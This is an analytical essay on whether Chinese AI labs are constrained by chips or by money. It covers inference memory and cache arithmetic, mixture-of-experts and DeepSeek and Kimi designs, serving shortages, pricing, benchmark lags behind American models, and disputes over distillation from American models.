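Each pass takes about two FLOP per token for each active parameter, one to multiply and one to add. A model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters therefore needs 140 billion FLOP per token. At the 400 trillion useful FLOP per second assumed earlier, one H100 would have enough compute for about 2,900 tokens a second.

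The chip must also fetch the parameters from memory for every pass. At one byte each, they take up 70 GB, and an H100's memory delivers at most about 3,350 GB per second, enough for 48 passes a second. A single user would get 48 tokens a second and use less than 2% of the chip's calculating power. Operators therefore serve many users in the same pass, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. About 60 users would use all of this H100's calculating power.

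The stored context usually prevents that. Before a model produces each token, it uses a step called attention to draw on earlier tokens. For each token, every layer computes a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which contains the information they take from it. Servers store these in a key-value cache because recomputing them for the whole text at every step would waste a great deal of computation.

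For each token, a common design stores eight keys and eight values per layer, each made of 128 two-byte numbers. That is 4,096 bytes per token per layer, or 3.3 GB for a 10,000-token conversation with an 80-layer model. The H100 has 80 GB of memory and the parameters take up 70, so it can store the context of only three such conversations, though it could do the calculations for 60 users.

### How the labs reduce it

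Mixture-of-experts models need less calculation because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Each layer's main block of parameters is divided into many "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts per layer and uses six per token, plus one shared by all tokens. The newest models from DeepSeek and Moonshot use less than 5% of their parameters for each token.

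| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |

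The K2 and K3 figures come from Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) and its model card *Kimi K3*. Mixture-of-experts does not save memory, because different users need different experts and the server has to keep all of them loaded in memory.

DeepSeek shrank the cache with multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in its V2 model in 2024. Attention runs many comparisons in parallel, called "heads". V3 has 128 heads, and storing a full key and value for each would take 32,768 numbers per token per layer. With latent attention, the server stores one summary of 576 numbers, and the chips rebuild the keys and values from it when needed. This takes some extra calculation but uses a quarter of the memory of the common design.

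V4 compresses the cache further by merging neighbouring tokens. In about half its layers, every four tokens become one cache entry, and in the others, every 128 do. Because merging loses detail, the model also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the chips use. In V4's lightly compressed layers, a small component called an indexer scores all the cache entries, and the model then attends only to the 1,024 highest-scoring ones in the Pro version, or 512 in Flash. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also uses sparse attention, but it runs one indexer for every four sparse-attention layers, so it searches a quarter as often, according to the model card cited in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026).

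Moonshot took another route with K3. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing cache with a single fixed-size matrix that the model updates after each token, as codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains. The other 24 layers still need a growing cache. Moonshot claims that decoding is up to 6.3 times faster with a million tokens of context, according to SemiAnalysis.

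Storing numbers at lower precision reduces the memory that the parameters and the cache take up. DeepSeek stores each of the experts' parameters in 4 bits instead of the usual 8 or 16, and most numbers in the cache in 8. Rounding a finished model can make its answers worse, so DeepSeek and Moonshot imitated the rounding during the later stages of training, which lets the model adapt. DeepSeek notes that today's chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so for now the main benefit is lower memory use.

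The last method is to reuse the cache. At each step, a coding assistant sends the model the whole conversation again, with a little new text at the end. If the server has kept the cache from the previous step, it only has to process the new text. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that its service finds more than 90% of coding input in the cache. DeepSeek writes its caches to disk, which is much cheaper than keeping them in the chips' memory, and compression makes the files small enough to read back quickly.

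Combining these methods takes a lot of engineering. A server can cut off an ordinary cache where two conversations diverge, but it can't do this with K3's fixed-size matrix, because the matrix changes with every token. An earlier post by vLLM (2026), which makes open-source software for serving models, describes how its engineers had to change the core of the software so that K3 could reuse saved context without storing the matrix at very short intervals.

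### One server, with and without the remedies

V4-Pro can take in a million tokens, roughly the length of seven or eight novels. DeepSeek has published enough detail to estimate the cache for a conversation of that length:

- Each cache entry has 512 numbers. DeepSeek stores 64 of them in two bytes and the rest in one, which makes 576 bytes.
- In the lightly compressed layers, each entry also needs a search key for the indexer, which takes another 64 bytes at 4 bits per number.
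- About 30 layers hold 250,000 entries of 640 bytes each, or 4.8 GB in total.
- The other 31 layers hold about 7,800 entries of 576 bytes each, or 0.14 GB.

The total is about 4.9 GB. The common design described above would need 250 GB for the same 61 layers, so V4's cache is about 2% of that size, which agrees with DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek also reports that V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's, so V3.2 would need about 49 GB.

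A server with eight B300s has 2,304 GB of memory. V4-Pro takes up 1,600 GB of it at one byte per parameter, or about 830 GB with the experts in 4 bits. The next table shows how many million-token conversations fit in the remaining memory.

| Cache design | Cache per conversation | Conversations, parameters in 8 bits | Conversations, experts in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common design | 250 GB | 2 | 5 |
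| As in DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49 GB | 14 | 30 |
| As in DeepSeek-V4 | 4.9 GB | 140 | 300 |

The 300 users would also get their answers at a reasonable speed. The server's memory can deliver about 64,000 GB per second. Each pass has to read roughly 1,000 GB, which includes about 0.6 GB of cache per user and nearly all the experts, since 300 users together need almost every one. The server could therefore make about 60 passes and write some 19,000 tokens per second. With the common design, the five users' caches alone would take up 1,250 GB per pass, and the server would write fewer than 250 tokens per second.

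Both speeds are upper limits, because they assume that memory always runs at its rated speed and that the chips never wait for one another. The counts also leave no memory for working space. Still, the difference is about 80-fold. A server of this kind cost nearly $3 million on the Chinese grey market in November 2026. At that price, the equipment would cost about $600,000 per user with five users and about $10,000 per user with 300.

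The advantage is much smaller for ordinary chats. A 10,000-token conversation needs only 2.5 GB in the common design, so nearly 600 of them would fit on the server and memory would no longer be the main problem. Long contexts matter most for agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps and keep rereading their own notes and files. V4's design suits coding agents, which Liang told his investors were the most important thing to work on at this stage, according to the Chinese outlet elsewhere.

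### Why some cheap models are so big

A lab that is saving compute can still build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the server needs, but the active parameters determine most of the calculation, in both training and use.

V4-Pro's pre-training took about 10^25 FLOP, at six FLOP per active parameter for each of its 33 trillion tokens. That is about 28 days on 10,000 H100s, which would cost about $18 million to rent at October's price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. If the model had used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, the rental would have cost about $600 million. A lab would never build that model, because a much smaller one without experts could match V4-Pro, but the comparison shows how cheaply a lab can add parameters by using experts.

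The additional parameters seem to help mainly with knowledge. DeepSeek gave three of its base models, which have had only pre-training, a test of short factual questions called SimpleQA Verified. V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) scored 30.1%, V3.2 (671 billion) scored 28.3%, and V4-Pro scored 55.2%. The gaps were much smaller on reasoning and coding, and V4-Pro scored below V3.2 on one coding test. V4-Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, so its total size may not explain all of the difference.

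DeepSeek and Moonshot have expanded their models differently. Between V3.2 and V4-Pro, DeepSeek multiplied total parameters by 2.4 but active parameters by only 1.3. Moonshot multiplied both by about three between K2 and K3, so K3 needs about three times as much calculation per token before any savings on attention. Moonshot says, based on its own measurement, that better methods make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* explains this efficiency as the improvement in the model for a given amount of training compute.

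### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's reputation for cheap training comes mostly from the $5.576 million figure in its December 2024 technical report on V3. The company calculated it from 2.788 million hours of training time on H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

The figure is plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 330 trillion useful FLOP per second for each chip, a little below the rate assumed here for an H100.

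But it covers only the final run and, as DeepSeek itself pointed out, excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, training methods and data. If the final run takes a fifth of a project's compute, the whole project would have cost about $28 million in rent. That doesn't include salaries or the later reinforcement learning that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek also used a cluster of 2,048 H800s rather than renting chips at $2 an hour. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the cluster would have cost about $80 million to buy.

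The published cost is therefore good evidence of efficient engineering, but it does not reliably indicate how much money a lab needs, because a developer with $6 million and no cluster could not have repeated the project.

### The serving shortage

Chinese labs were short of chips for serving users by the summer of 2025. A few days after launching K2 that July, Moonshot acknowledged on X that the model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW", Mint reported. Slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common at Chinese labs, and DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar problems.

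Washington had stopped sales of the H20, China's preferred inference chip, in April. Mint concluded that inference was holding the industry back more than training was, because the best-funded Chinese labs were still launching training runs similar in scale to those of Western labs. It added that a lab can earn back training costs over a model's lifetime but cannot recover losses on inference. The lack of H20s suggests a chip limit, but the argument about losses is about money and would apply equally to a lab that could buy any chip.

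Mint also compared Moonshot with Alibaba, which had fewer problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was about a quarter the size of Moonshot's K2, and Alibaba had its own large cloud to run it on. But Alibaba was also much richer than Moonshot, so the comparison can't show whether a shortage of chips or of money held Moonshot back.

By the time Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, it had raised far more money than before, but it still had to pause new subscriptions for lack of compute, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Hindustan Times reported in August that some services from Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud division were selling out within minutes. Justin Lin of Alibaba had complained in January that serving customers used up most of Chinese companies' compute. Of these companies, Alibaba best fits the view that chips are the limit, because it could borrow cheaply and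 had already planned to spend tens of billions of dollars. Moonshot's case is less clear, since K3 is three times as expensive to run as K2 and no operator can add servers within a week to meet a sudden rush.

The shortage cannot be the original reason for the efficient designs. DeepSeek published its latent attention in the spring of 2024, more than a year before K2's slow launch. American controls were already in force, but DeepSeek's chatbot did not yet have a mass audience. The shortage probably made other labs adopt such methods faster. In July 2025 Z.ai launched GLM-4.5 and a smaller version, GLM-4.5 Air, and advertised their speed and efficiency.

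Releasing open weights is another way to cope with scarce chips. Mint argued that if DeepSeek cannot easily get Nvidia chips, an American host such as Hugging Face can, so people can still use the model. Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) thanks 21 companies that served the model from its launch, including Amazon, Google and Baidu. Outside hosting helps a lab's reputation more than its income, since many hosts pay the lab nothing. Chinese labs were already releasing open weights before the shortage, and Liang gives other reasons for doing so, such as his staff's pride in their work.

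### What a task costs

Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input to K3, $0.30 per million tokens of cached input, and $15 per million tokens of output. Anthropic charged the same $3 and $15 for its mid-range Sonnet models in 2025, so K3 is cheap only compared with the strongest American models. In August, Hindustan Times wrote that K3 had 95% of the ability of Anthropic's Fable 5 on widely used benchmarks and was 70% cheaper to use.

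The coding job used earlier to compare hosts sends the model 10 million tokens and gets 1 million back. On K3, it would cost $45 with none of the input cached. With 90% of the input cached, it would cost $20.70: $2.70 for the cached text, $3 for the new text and $15 for the output. If K3 is 70% cheaper than Fable 5 across the whole bill, the same job would cost about $69 on Fable 5. It would cost $2 at list price on Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, though that model would probably do it less well.

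Prices per token can mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and customers normally pay for that text too. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash could match V4-Pro on reasoning tests if it had a larger thinking budget. K3 went on sale with its thinking effort set to the maximum. If a model with a 70% lower price needed three times as many tokens, the customer would save only 10%.

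Prices also don't show what the labs pay to run their models. In February 2025 DeepSeek published a cost analysis that put its income for an average day at $562,027, or 545% above cost, according to ChinaTalk. That implies a daily cost of about $87,000, enough to rent about 1,800 GPUs at $2 an hour. The income was theoretical, because DeepSeek priced all the text at R1's full rate, though the chatbot was free and some business customers paid less. But the cost estimate suggests that DeepSeek could run one of the world's most popular chatbots at the time on fewer than 2,000 chips.

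Liang told investors, with some pride, about one price cut. DeepSeek had priced a model high because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter of that, and people cheered in the company's chat group. Setting a high price to limit demand is a way of rationing chips, whatever the lab thinks a fair price would be.

### Strategy or necessity?

Liang described low costs as both a choice and a response to scarcity. He said they came from DeepSeek's continued efforts to design for lower costs, and that he wanted costs to be affordable, "especially" while compute was short. He also said that efficient calculation lets a lab with limited compute train a larger model, whereas big companies can solve the same problem by adding resources. He believes that larger models are better, so he sees efficiency as a way to reach a larger scale, not a substitute for it.

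The larger the share of its chips a lab uses to serve users, the more training capacity it gains from efficient serving. Suppose a lab has 20,000 H100s and uses 80% of them to serve users, which leaves 4,000 for research and training. If its engineers halve the chips needed for serving, they free 8,000, and the lab has 12,000 for research and training, three times as many as before. A lab that used only 20% of its chips for serving would go from 16,000 to 18,000. Lin's complaint about customers therefore suggests that Chinese labs have more to gain from efficient inference than a lab that can put most of its chips into research.

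The labs may not keep all the freed chips for training. They need revenue, and if users are already queuing, a model that uses less compute per request lets them serve more users with the same hardware.

American labs want efficient models too. V4's cache design builds on multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer published at Google in 2019 to speed up decoding. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them for each token, about the same share as K3. It stores its experts in 4 bits. The American labs keep the designs of their strongest models secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese models are more efficient overall. Chinese labs may be using similar methods and publishing more of them.

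The clearest difference may be in the number of active parameters. Liang guessed that the largest models had about 800 billion, compared with 104 billion for K3. If he is right, American labs use their efficiency gains to build much bigger models, which Chinese labs lack the compute to train or serve. A shortage of either money or chips would keep Chinese models small, so the size difference would not show which one limits the labs.

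Engineering effort also doesn't show whether Chinese labs are short of chips or money, since either shortage would make the work worthwhile. Hindustan Times suggests that Chinese companies spent some of the money they might have used for Nvidia's best chips on getting better results from inferior ones. DeepSeek's training runs repeatedly became unstable, and its researchers fixed the problem with two techniques, though they admit they don't fully understand how these work.

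Some details in the reports suggest that a shortage of chips was a factor. DeepSeek tested its faster method for running experts on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, and found a gain of 50% to 73% over strong alternatives in ordinary serving. Making software work well on two kinds of chip takes extra time. A lab short only of money would have less reason to do this, since it could rent small numbers of Nvidia chips at about the world price.

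Moonshot's benchmark notes contain a similar clue. For one test, it ran K3 and two American models on H20s instead of the H100s in the official setup, and for another it had to recalibrate the tasks for the H20. It also used an L20, another reduced Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, to demonstrate a compiler that K3 had written. Renting a few H100s for such tests would have been cheap, so the use of H20s suggests that Moonshot already had them. But it may only have been convenient, and a company short of money might also own the weaker chips.

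K3 also shows a limit to what efficient design can do. With its parameters in 4 bits, the model takes up about 1.4 TB, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives launch instructions for running it on eight GPUs. Moonshot, however, recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast links between them. Each chip then holds only a few experts and handles more users' requests for each one, so it does more computation each time it reads from memory. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks are built for this, but Chinese labs cannot freely buy them. Unless Huawei can supply enough of its own large systems, the cheapest way to run China's largest open model therefore depends on hardware that the export controls are meant to keep out of the country.

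## What the performance gap can and cannot prove

A lab short of computing power would be expected to build weaker models, whether it lacks chips or the money to buy them. Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about half a year on most measures, which is surprisingly close for developers with so much less computing power.

### Measuring the lag in months

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. Testers often combine the results into an index. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 152 in December 2025. Analysts measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months by finding when an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

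The figure for any one model is much less certain. Epoch AI's range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153. American scores rose from 130 in June 2024 to 152 in December 2025, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, the 13-point range equals about eleven months of progress.

Epoch AI measures the lag from public release dates, which can also understate it, because American labs often keep their strongest models internal for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lag for this reason.

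The lag also rises and falls with the release calendar. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model every six months, and each one matches what American labs had released four months earlier. The lag is four months on release day, grows to ten months just before the next release, and averages seven. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The model had not changed, but American companies had released better ones.

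Other testers find similar lags but disagree about the trend. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The index published by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, showed a roughly constant gap. The UK's AI Security Institute found in its own tests that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

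CAISI also rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, about level with GPT-5.2, from the previous December. In the latest comparison, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Scores that cannot be compared

In August 2026, Hindustan Times put K3 at 95% of the ability of Anthropic's Fable 5. In late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 72% of Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65. From these figures, Chinese models appear to have fallen much further behind in four months.

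Much of the difference may come from the measurement. Artificial Analysis changed its method in the preceding weeks, and Chinese models did worse on the benchmarks it added, such as one that tracks how often a model makes things up. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that earlier in 2026 the same index gave Z.ai's GLM-5 a score of 50 and Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 53. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 47 then, the same as the much newer K3.1 Pro in November. Moonshot almost certainly made progress in between, so the scale must have changed.

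Percentage gaps are also hard to interpret when scores are close to the maximum. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was 3% behind the best American model on LiveBench, another benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the American model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). If the maximum is 100, V4.1 Flash lost about 14% more points than the American model. Measuring the lag in months avoids some of these problems, because it compares models on the same test at the same time.

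### Why so few months?

On the measures given earlier, American developers have roughly six to twenty times the resources of Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress puts the ratio between the top labs at 16 to 1, even after counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk.

Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, the institute estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* adds that closing half of that gap is equivalent to having about four times as many chips. Both figures fit a rule in which each doubling of the compute ratio adds about three and a quarter months to the lead. Under that rule, a ratio of 6 to 1 would produce a lead of about eight months, and 20 to 1 about fourteen.

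Returns to compute therefore diminish steeply. Epoch AI's estimates for models released in the summer of 2025 give a rough check:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |

Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as Alibaba's model and scored two points more, which is less than two months of progress. GPT-5 used 14 times as much and was about four months ahead. Epoch AI calls the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative and thinks xAI's models were probably inefficient for their size. The figures also leave out the experiments before each final run, where a lab with more chips has a large advantage.

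Diminishing returns explain why the expected lag is about a year rather than a decade, but not why the measured lag is only about half that.

American labs also have efficient engineers, which weakens the usual explanation that Chinese labs stay close through efficient engineering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from the same technique. Testing new methods takes a lot of compute, which favours the richer labs, and those labs can also copy the designs that Chinese labs publish.

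Copying American methods helps more with catching up. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less compute. But a lab that learns a new method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and usually longer to make it work. Epoch AI doubts that copying alone could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

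Chinese labs may be further behind than their benchmark scores suggest. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has helped to train open models in the United States, argues in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Chinese labs need publicity and so approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look closer to American labs than they are. CAISI's private tests give this some support. DeepSeek presented V4-Pro as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in those tests it was closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that American labs also buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, but it still judges GLM-5.3 to be probably narrower than its strongest American rivals.

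### Distillation

To distil a stronger model (the teacher), a lab sends it thousands or millions of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones.

Distillation has become more valuable as training has changed. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A student model can learn the resulting skills without the compute used on all the failed attempts. A small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own strongest model.

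What the student learns depends heavily on its size and on the test. Epoch AI lists how well versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did after training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
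| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the teacher's ability in mathematics, but it did little better than guessing on GPQA, a test with four possible answers to each question. A lab could make distillation look far more powerful than it is by choosing favorable tests.

Distillation does not remove the need for chips either. Lambert notes that a model must generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning, which takes most of the computing. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards.

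Estimates of distillation's effect on the national gap vary. The Institute for Progress thinks it recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, based partly on the R1 experiments. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, told Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap could almost double. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold. Lambert doubts that it is crucial or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

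### Accusations, denials and new defences

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them and DeepSeek for only 150,000, which Lambert considers too few to have affected V4 much. By September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, most of them from Alibaba. That month the FBI and two other US agencies also accused Chinese developers of targeted distillation. All these counts come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping rivals away from its models.

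Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Its article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says Beijing has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique but that they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, quotes a US official who calls industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one of several factors.

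Nobody seriously disputes that Chinese researchers train models on the outputs of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The practice is not illegal, and some American developers, including Zyphra, do it too. People disagree about the scale of the practice, whether the researchers have permission, and how much it helps.

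The American labs tightened their defences against distillation in the autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, so distillers pay for failed attempts. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. Anthropic measured reasoning text, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The article also reports that Anthropic named Z.ai as having tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

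A 99% fall in harvested reasoning would not mean a 99% fall in what Chinese labs learn. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. ChinaTalk adds that a model's actions in coding work, such as editing a file or running a test, remain visible to the customer. A lab can train on those actions, check the code by running it, and do its own reinforcement learning afterwards.

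### A substitute for chips and for money

Distillation is cheap. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns that Anthropic described in February. Those tokens would cost about $2 million to $6 million at $15 per million, the 2025 price of output from Anthropic's mid-range models, compared with about $18 million in rent for V4-Pro's pre-training. Paying human experts to write comparable material would cost far more than distillation, according to the Zyphra essay.

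Distillation also needs no Chinese chips, because the teacher model runs on American ones. CNAS (2026) warns that this frees Chinese developers' limited compute for other uses. Lambert describes distillation as a way for labs with more money than they can spend on chips to get more compute. He adds that a cluster requires a large financial commitment, while a lab pays for a model's answers only as it uses them, so distillation suits labs short of cash just as well.

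Distillation makes it harder to use the performance gap as evidence of a shortage of chips or money, because a lab short of either has a reason to distil. If the lab succeeds, its models will be better than its own resources would allow, and the gap will understate the shortage.

ByteDance is the closest thing to a test of what happens without distillation. Hindustan Times reported that its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that this was making it fall behind. He argued that copying could close the gap but hardly ever put a lab in front. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a report that he also wanted to avoid angering the White House. ByteDance has more money and more chips than any independent lab, so his admission suggests that distillation helps a good deal. But a founder whose models lag may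 prefer to attribute the lag to a principled decision.

### What the gap can show

The lag is decent evidence that resources matter. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, which has far more compute, and even the richest Chinese companies have lagged. If Chinese engineers could fully make up for having fewer chips, at least one of their models should have led at some point.

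The performance gap cannot show whether a lab is short of chips or money. Two labs with 12,500 chips each and equally good engineers will train models that perform equally well on benchmarks, even if one lab ran out of money and the other bought every chip the rules allowed. In written testimony to a US House committee in April, Chan blamed the start-ups' lack of compute on both export controls and limited capital.

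The gap also measures only the best models, which may be the last thing a chip shortage affects. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A lab with too few chips can put most of them into one flagship model and stay close on benchmarks, while it runs fewer experiments and makes its customers wait. A lab could therefore be only six months behind and still be severely short of chips.

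### If the gap widens after November 2026

Tom's Hardware expects the lag to reach as much as nine months if distillation becomes harder. Any widening will be tempting evidence that the November rule worked and that chips were the limit all along, but the new defences against distillation came only a month before the rule. The institute's figures suggest how much each change might add to the lag:

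| Change | Extra lag |
|---|---|
| China loses a quarter of its compute | 1.3 months |
| A lab loses half of its compute | 3.3 months |
| Distillation stops completely | 6.5 months |

These numbers are rough, and distillation will probably not stop completely. But even losing all remote access, which provides nearly a quarter of China's compute, would have a small effect on the lag compared with its past swings between four and 14 months in Epoch AI's estimates. If the lag grew by three months or more across all the labs, lost distillation would more likely be the main cause than lost rentals.

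A single lab could suffer more from the rule. If Moonshot released a major model only every twelve months, as it fears, the average lag in the earlier example would rise from seven months to ten, even if each new model were still as close to the American frontier on release day.

Much of the training for a model released in early 2027 will have run on chips that its developer could still rent before the February deadline. So a gap that widens before the spring is more likely to reflect the October defences, faster American progress or another change in an index than the rule. An unchanged gap would not prove that the rule had failed either, because Chinese companies can draw on stockpiles for a while and a slowdown at the American labs would also hold the gap steady.

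Comparing Chinese labs with each other would be more informative than looking at the national gap. Anthropic attributes by far the largest distillation campaign to Alibaba, which also has a stockpile of Nvidia chips and designs its own. If Alibaba fell back as far as Moonshot, the loss of distillation would be the more likely cause. If Moonshot fell back much further than Alibaba, its lost rentals would be the more likely cause, but only if it could still raise money as easily as it did in the summer of 2026. Moonshot's next funding round or planned listing would be better evidence of its ability to raise money than any benchmark.
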